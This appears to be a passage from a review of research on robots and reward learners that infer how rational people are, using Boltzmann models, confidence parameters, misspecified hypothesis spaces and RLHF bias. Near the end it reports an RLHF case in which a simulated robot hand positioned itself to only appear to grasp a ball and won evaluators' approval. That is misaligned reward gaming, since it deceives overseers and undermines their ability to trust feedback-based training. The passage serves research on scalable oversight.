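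A graphics processor can move all the copies at once. Running compiled code, it took 0.008 seconds to make a ten-step forecast for one person. Lu and colleagues report a 300-fold speed-up over uncompiled code on an ordinary processor. Compiled code on the same ordinary processor took 0.229 seconds, so the graphics processor itself accounts for a speed-up of only about 29 times.

The experiments used a wheeled robot with a top speed of 1.1 metres per second, in a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres. A single fixed camera tracked the people, who walked between goals while the robot patrolled. With five people and 21 possible goals, the system produced 11 forecasts per second, and the robot averaged 0.7 metres per second. The system produced 45 forecasts per second with two people, eight possible goals and a different planner.

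At first the robot was too cautious around groups, because the forecasts filled most of the free space. Lu and colleagues fixed this by ruling out fast steps for anyone who appeared to be standing still. This frees a lot of floor space, but the forecasts no longer include sudden starts, and a person who has stopped to look at a shelf is likely to make one next.

Other choices also made the robot less cautious than the 2018 drone. Its collision threshold was 10% instead of 1%, and when the planner that searched for a complete route found no safe path, the robot kept following its previous one. To combine the predictions for several people, Lu and colleagues took the highest probability at each position. If two people each had a 9% chance of being at the same spot, the robot would treat the risk as 9%, although the chance of at least one being there would be about 17% if they moved independently.

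The trials included near misses, which Lu and colleagues attribute to inaccurate tracking and to mismatches between model and reality. They did not use a bound on tracking error, but suggest adding one through FaSTrack. Such a bound would account for the robot straying from its path, but not for a wrong forecast of where a person will go. Lu and colleagues give no count of the near misses and no comparison with a fixed β. The trials therefore show that a robot can infer confidence fast enough to use it while moving at close to walking pace, but not how much this contributes to safety.

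### When people react to the robot

Lu and colleagues noticed that people often adjusted their movements to the robot, which the forecasts did not account for. Fridovich-Keil had argued that one of the main benefits of inferring β is robustness to such omissions, because a person who steps aside for the robot fits the model badly and the robot becomes more careful. But the robot then becomes more cautious just when the person is making room for it, as happened in Tian and colleagues' simulated roundabouts when the model left out drivers' reactions. Tian and colleagues' own model, which includes those reactions, was less cautious than traditional safety methods on recordings of real traffic.

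Another option is to plan for everyone together. Later in the same dissertation, Fridovich-Keil models the robot and the people around it as players in a game, each trying to reach a goal and avoid the others, and demonstrates this with a wheeled robot and two people. The robot can then account for how people will respond to its plan. But the game leaves out the randomness in people's choices, which Fridovich-Keil describes as a simplification for a first step, so it has no equivalent of β to indicate when a person is not behaving as predicted.

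In *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025) make the uncertainty in predictions of people's movement depend on the robot's plan. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a margin wide enough to cover a chosen share of a predictor's past errors. Since people may move differently around a different robot path, they simulate how a crowd would respond to the current plan, measure the prediction errors in that simulation, and plan again with the new margins. In simulated crowds of various densities, the method balanced efficiency, consideration for people and accurate margins well. On a real pavement, the accuracy of those margins would depend on how closely the simulated crowd matched real people, whereas a robot that infers β uses evidence from the people in front of it.

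## Learning what people want when the model of them is wrong

In reward learning, a robot uses what a person does to infer what the robot itself should aim for. A mistake can affect everything the robot does afterwards, whereas a drone replaces its forecast of a walking person after a few seconds. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues applied inferred confidence to reward learning in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) and extended the method in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020).

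In one example, a robot arm carries a tilted cup and a person pushes the arm to turn the cup upright. The arm's hypothesis space, the set of objectives it can consider, covers only the cup's distance from the table. The push also changes the cup's height a little, so the arm learns a preference about height that the person does not have. As the person keeps pushing, the arm's path starts to oscillate.

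The usual learning rule causes this error. The robot gives each path a cost, which is the negative of its reward: θ·Φ(path), where Φ lists the features of the path and θ their weights. Here the only feature is the distance from the table, added up along the path. After a push, the robot works out the path that the push would produce and updates its weights:

new θ = old θ − α(Φ(pushed path) − Φ(planned path))

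The number α sets how fast the robot learns. If α is 0.1 and the twist happens to cut the summed distance from 10 to 8, the weight on staying low rises by 0.2. The rule treats every change in a known feature as intentional.

### Checking whether any objective fits

A belief over θ alone would only compare the known objectives with each other. Bobu and colleagues therefore infer β together with θ, using the same Bayesian update as the drone, and call β "situational confidence". For a demonstration, in which the person guides the arm along a whole path x, the Boltzmann model becomes

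P(x | θ, β) = exp(−β θ·Φ(x)) / Σ exp(−β θ·Φ(x′))

where the sum runs over the possible paths x′. At β = 0, each of N possible paths has probability 1/N whatever θ is, so Bayes' rule gives

new b(θ) = (1/N) b(θ) / Σ (1/N) b(θ′) = b(θ)

The demonstration leaves the belief about θ unchanged. If the robot puts most of its belief on values of β near zero, it learns almost nothing from the input.

The formula contains β and θ only as a product, so doubling θ and halving β does not change the probabilities. A robot that could adjust both freely could describe the same behaviour with a high β or a low one. Bobu and colleagues remove this ambiguity by giving every θ a length of 1, which makes β comparable between objectives. The walking model did not need this step because its reward counted each metre as one unit.

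The size of β depends on how the designer measures the features. Changing from metres to centimetres makes a distance feature 100 times larger and its β 100 times smaller. Bobu and colleagues suggest using a few simulated demonstrations to decide what counts as a low β for a given task. The scale also matters when a system combines several people's preferences, since someone who answers consistently can look like someone who cares more. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) corrects for this by estimating each person's β and dividing that person's fitted weights by it.

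### Demonstrations with a cup of coffee

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to just above a table, past a laptop. The robot considered three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. It held a joint belief over 19 combinations of weights and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100.

| What people tried to do | Could the robot represent it? | What the robot inferred |
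|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right objective, with high confidence in 10 of 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | No clear objective, with low confidence |
| Keep the cup away from their own body, from a different starting position | No | A confident preference about the laptop from some paths, low confidence from others |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear objective from one demonstration, the right one from all 12 together |

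In the laptop test, two people brought the cup too close to the laptop, so the robot's most likely β was about 1 when it used all 12 demonstrations, compared with 100 when it used only one of the best. But with all 12, its belief about θ was more concentrated on the right objective, which shows that more demonstrations can make a robot more certain of what people want even as β falls.

The table test went less well because the feature added up the cup's distance from the table at every point on the path. The ideal demonstration would lower the cup to the table immediately and then move it along the surface. Most people lowered it gradually, which the robot treated as noise even though its hypothesis space included the right objective.

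The main failure came in demonstrations from the second starting position in which people kept the cup away from their bodies. Some of their paths also stayed well clear of the laptop, and from one of these the robot confidently inferred that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Other people kept the cup away from their bodies but ignored the laptop, and the robot had low confidence when it learned from their paths. When it used all 12 demonstrations together, its confidence stayed low, and it slightly favored the laptop objective.

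A high β therefore shows that some objective fits, but that objective can be the wrong one. Bobu and colleagues consider the inference reasonable, since a robot that avoids the laptop would still do the original task well. This is true only while the laptop stays where it is. If someone moved it to the far side of the table, avoiding it could bring the coffee closer to the person. Larger hypothesis spaces make the problem worse because they contain more objectives that might fit by coincidence. To address this, Bobu and colleagues propose collecting more demonstrations in more varied situations.

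*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) separates correlated features by letting the person move objects while the robot's motion stays fixed. If the person moves only a laptop, no other object can explain the change. In one test, the robot needed to avoid a laptop but not the cup beside it. None of the models could single out the laptop from movements of the robot, but one came close to the true preference when it learned from movements of the laptop. The researchers produced these examples themselves, so the test does not show whether ordinary users would make such informative changes.

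### Measuring wasted effort

A push arrives while the arm is moving, and updating a joint belief over β and continuous weights would take too long. For corrections, Bobu and colleagues instead estimate β from the effort that the person seems to have wasted. They assume that people first decide how the features of the path should change and then push no harder than they need to. If u is the actual push and u* is the weakest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, the estimate is

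β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push, which is seven for an arm with seven joints, and λ sets how much effort counts in the model. The formula comes from the log-probability of the push, which is approximately

(k/2) log β − βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) + constant

A higher β raises the log β term but also increases the penalty for wasted effort. The estimate is the β that maximizes the total.

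Suppose λ is 1 and a push has a squared strength of 10. If the weakest equivalent push has a squared strength of 9.5, β is 7. If it is 3, β is 0.5. A person who wants the cup lower and pushes straight down uses little more force than needed, so β is high. Someone who twists the cup upright and lowers it by accident uses far more force than the change in height required, so β is low.

To learn what values of β to expect, Bobu and colleagues recorded single pushes from 12 people who were deliberately correcting the cup's angle, its distance from the table or its distance from the person. They then calculated β both as if the robot knew the relevant feature and as if it did not. The estimates were significantly higher when it did (p = 0.0017) and close to zero when it did not. The robot uses these results to judge how likely it is that its features explain a new push, and scales its update to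 match. If it applied only a tenth of the usual update in the earlier example, the false change in the weight would shrink from 0.2 to 0.02.

Bobu and colleagues then ran a user study in which 12 people corrected the arm as it learned. The cup was too high in two tasks and tilted in the other two. For each fault, the robot knew the relevant feature in one task but not in the other. The researchers compared a robot that inferred β with one that applied the full update after every push. They measured regret, the difference between the features of the robot's path and those of the path participants were told to teach.

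When the robot did not know the relevant feature, inferring β led to significantly lower regret (p = 0.001). When it knew the feature, regret did not differ significantly (p = 0.9991), so inferring β did not noticeably slow useful learning. Participants also reported less unintended learning when the robot inferred β (p = 0.0046), but their ratings of how well it completed the task and understood them did not differ significantly.

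The benefit is limited to avoiding false lessons. A robot that cannot represent the cup's angle still does not learn to keep the cup upright. The recorded pushes also included corrections to height and angle, the same two faults as in the user study, so the study does not show how well the robot would recognise a kind of correction missing from those recordings.

### Ignoring a correction or asking about it

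When confidence is low, the drone leaves more room around a person, but the arm keeps its old objective. The arm gives way while the person is pushing, then returns to its planned path. This is cautious about learning but may not be safe. If someone pushes the arm away because it is bringing hot coffee too close, returning to the planned path puts them in danger again.

Bobu and colleagues also suggest that the robot could stop and ask for clarification when the most likely β is below a threshold for every θ. They propose this for joint tasks, such as carrying an object together. For a robot that works close to a person and receives occasional corrections, they say it may be appropriate to dismiss a correction the robot cannot explain. But an unexplained push may be a warning, especially when the robot is close to someone, so asking seems the better default there too. Their user study tested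 only reduced learning, not asking for clarification.

When β is low, the person may have pushed clumsily, made a systematic mistake or wanted something that the robot cannot represent, so the robot cannot work out what to ask from β alone. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing objective from a failure of the Boltzmann model.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, make the question more specific by giving each feature its own β. In their model, the probability of a path depends on the products β₁θ₁, β₂θ₂ and so on. A feature the person does not care about (θ = 0) therefore looks the same as one the person cares about but neglected while demonstrating (β = 0). The robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, names the ones it is unsure about, and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account.

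In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, demonstrations that followed such an explanation improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalised scale. Demonstrations without guidance worsened it by 0.018, and those given after people had watched the robot perform the task worsened it by 0.016. The explanations always named the right feature, so the study tested the value of asking but not the robot's ability to find the gap.

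The method also needs a list of candidate features in advance, so it can find a feature that people neglected only if the designer included it. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the robot also has a β for each feature, but it sets the values before each question, based on which features it expects the person to consider. Neither method infers an overall β to check whether the whole model is failing.

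A person can teach a missing feature directly with Feature Expansive Reward Learning, a 2021 method that Ngui and colleagues build on. To teach a robot about laptops, for example, the person moves the robot's arm from above the laptop to a place well away from it, and a neural network learns a feature whose value decreases along that path. The robot could request such a lesson when β is low.

### When mistakes follow a pattern

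The Boltzmann model treats people's mistakes as random, but real mistakes are often biased in one direction. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that the model also requires people to know the exact Q-value of every action, which they cannot do because their reasoning is limited.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with systematic biases, such as short-sightedness and excessive optimism. A robot that treated them as Boltzmann-rational, with β fixed at 10, could end up with a worse belief about the reward than if it had ignored their behaviour. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far ahead for them to consider. The robot concludes that the small reward is worth almost as much as the large one.

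Chan and colleagues did not test a robot that inferred β. Such a robot might have learned less from behaviour that fitted none of its objectives. But someone who always takes the nearby reward behaves just like someone who prefers it, so the robot could still become confident in the wrong objective.

Wrong assumptions about a person's options can have the same effect. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who notices only an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw a larger, cheaper packet infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In the worst case, such an error leads the robot to believe the opposite of the truth, but it is often harmless. The median loss of reward was zero for every type of error that Freedman and colleagues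 simulated.

A person's bias can even help a robot learn what they want, if the robot models the bias correctly. In Chan and colleagues' driving simulation, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever their preferred speed, so the robot learned almost nothing about that preference. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead tried to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and watching them removed about half of the robot's uncertainty about which of four rewards they had. In many of the simulations, a robot that knew the type of bias but not its exact strength still did better than one that used the Boltzmann model.

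Systematic bias also affects reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a language model's answers and developers train a reward model on their choices. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes a lower β for comparisons that a cognitive bias is likely to distort. This reduces the influence of those comparisons, but it treats the bias as noise and so loses information that a correct model of the bias could extract. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) describes a way to learn despite false answers, but it assumes that the true reward is in the hypothesis space, so it does not address the problem of the tilted cup.

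### How accurate the human model has to be

No human model will be perfect, so how well reward learning works depends on how much harm small errors do. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that, in the worst case, a small, adversarially chosen bias in behaviour can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. This can happen, for example, when two very different rewards explain someone's behaviour almost equally well, because a slight error in the human model can then make the wrong one fit better.

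Hong and colleagues also found conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model. The main condition is that the probability of the person's actions is log-concave in θ, meaning that its logarithm never curves upwards as θ varies. The probability therefore cannot have a second peak around a very different reward.

AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) summarises a separate mathematical analysis, which found that the Boltzmann model tolerates at least moderate misspecification, whereas a model of perfectly optimal behaviour is highly sensitive to it. Assuming the wrong β is a mild error if θ can have any length, because it only rescales the learned weights and leaves the ranking of paths unchanged. The errors in Hong and colleagues' worst case are much more damaging.

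In *Optimized Misalignment*, a talk dated 9 December, Dragan (2023) discussed what these results mean for AI alignment. Dragan, who co-wrote the 2018 drone paper, was then on leave from Berkeley to lead AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. She called the assumption that people are noisily rational "completely wrong", though sometimes useful, and said that log-concavity "probably is not true of human behavior, but almost". She concluded that better models of people will probably lead to better reward models, and that without them AI systems might be aligned to catastrophically bad reward models. She said that her long effort to model people had made little progress, and hoped that what large AI models have learned about human behaviour would help.

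*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of RLHF, explains that a reward model can fit people's existing comparisons well and still fail when developers train a system to maximise it. Training pushes the system towards answers that score highly, including kinds of answer that people never judged. The robot that mistook concern about a person's body for concern about a laptop would have a similar problem once someone moved the laptop.

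*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modelling what people think they are judging. In an early RLHF experiment, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball but appeared to be holding it, and the evaluators approved. A system with an accurate model of their beliefs could attribute their approval to grasping the ball instead of to placing the hand in front of it. Lowering β would only have reduced the influence of their feedback.

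In Lang and Forré's theory, a person's feedback is a sum over the features that matter to them. Each feature contributes the strength of the person's belief that it is present, multiplied by how much they value it. If the system knows these beliefs, it can infer the values from the feedback, though some ambiguity may remain. For instance, if the person always believes that two features occur together, their feedback cannot show which one they value. The ambiguity disappears when the person's beliefs vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur.

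Nobody can write down a person's beliefs exactly, so Lang and Forré also show that a less exact model of those beliefs can suffice if it is flexible enough to represent everything the true one could. They suggest building such a model from a large AI model's internal representations, but have not tested this.
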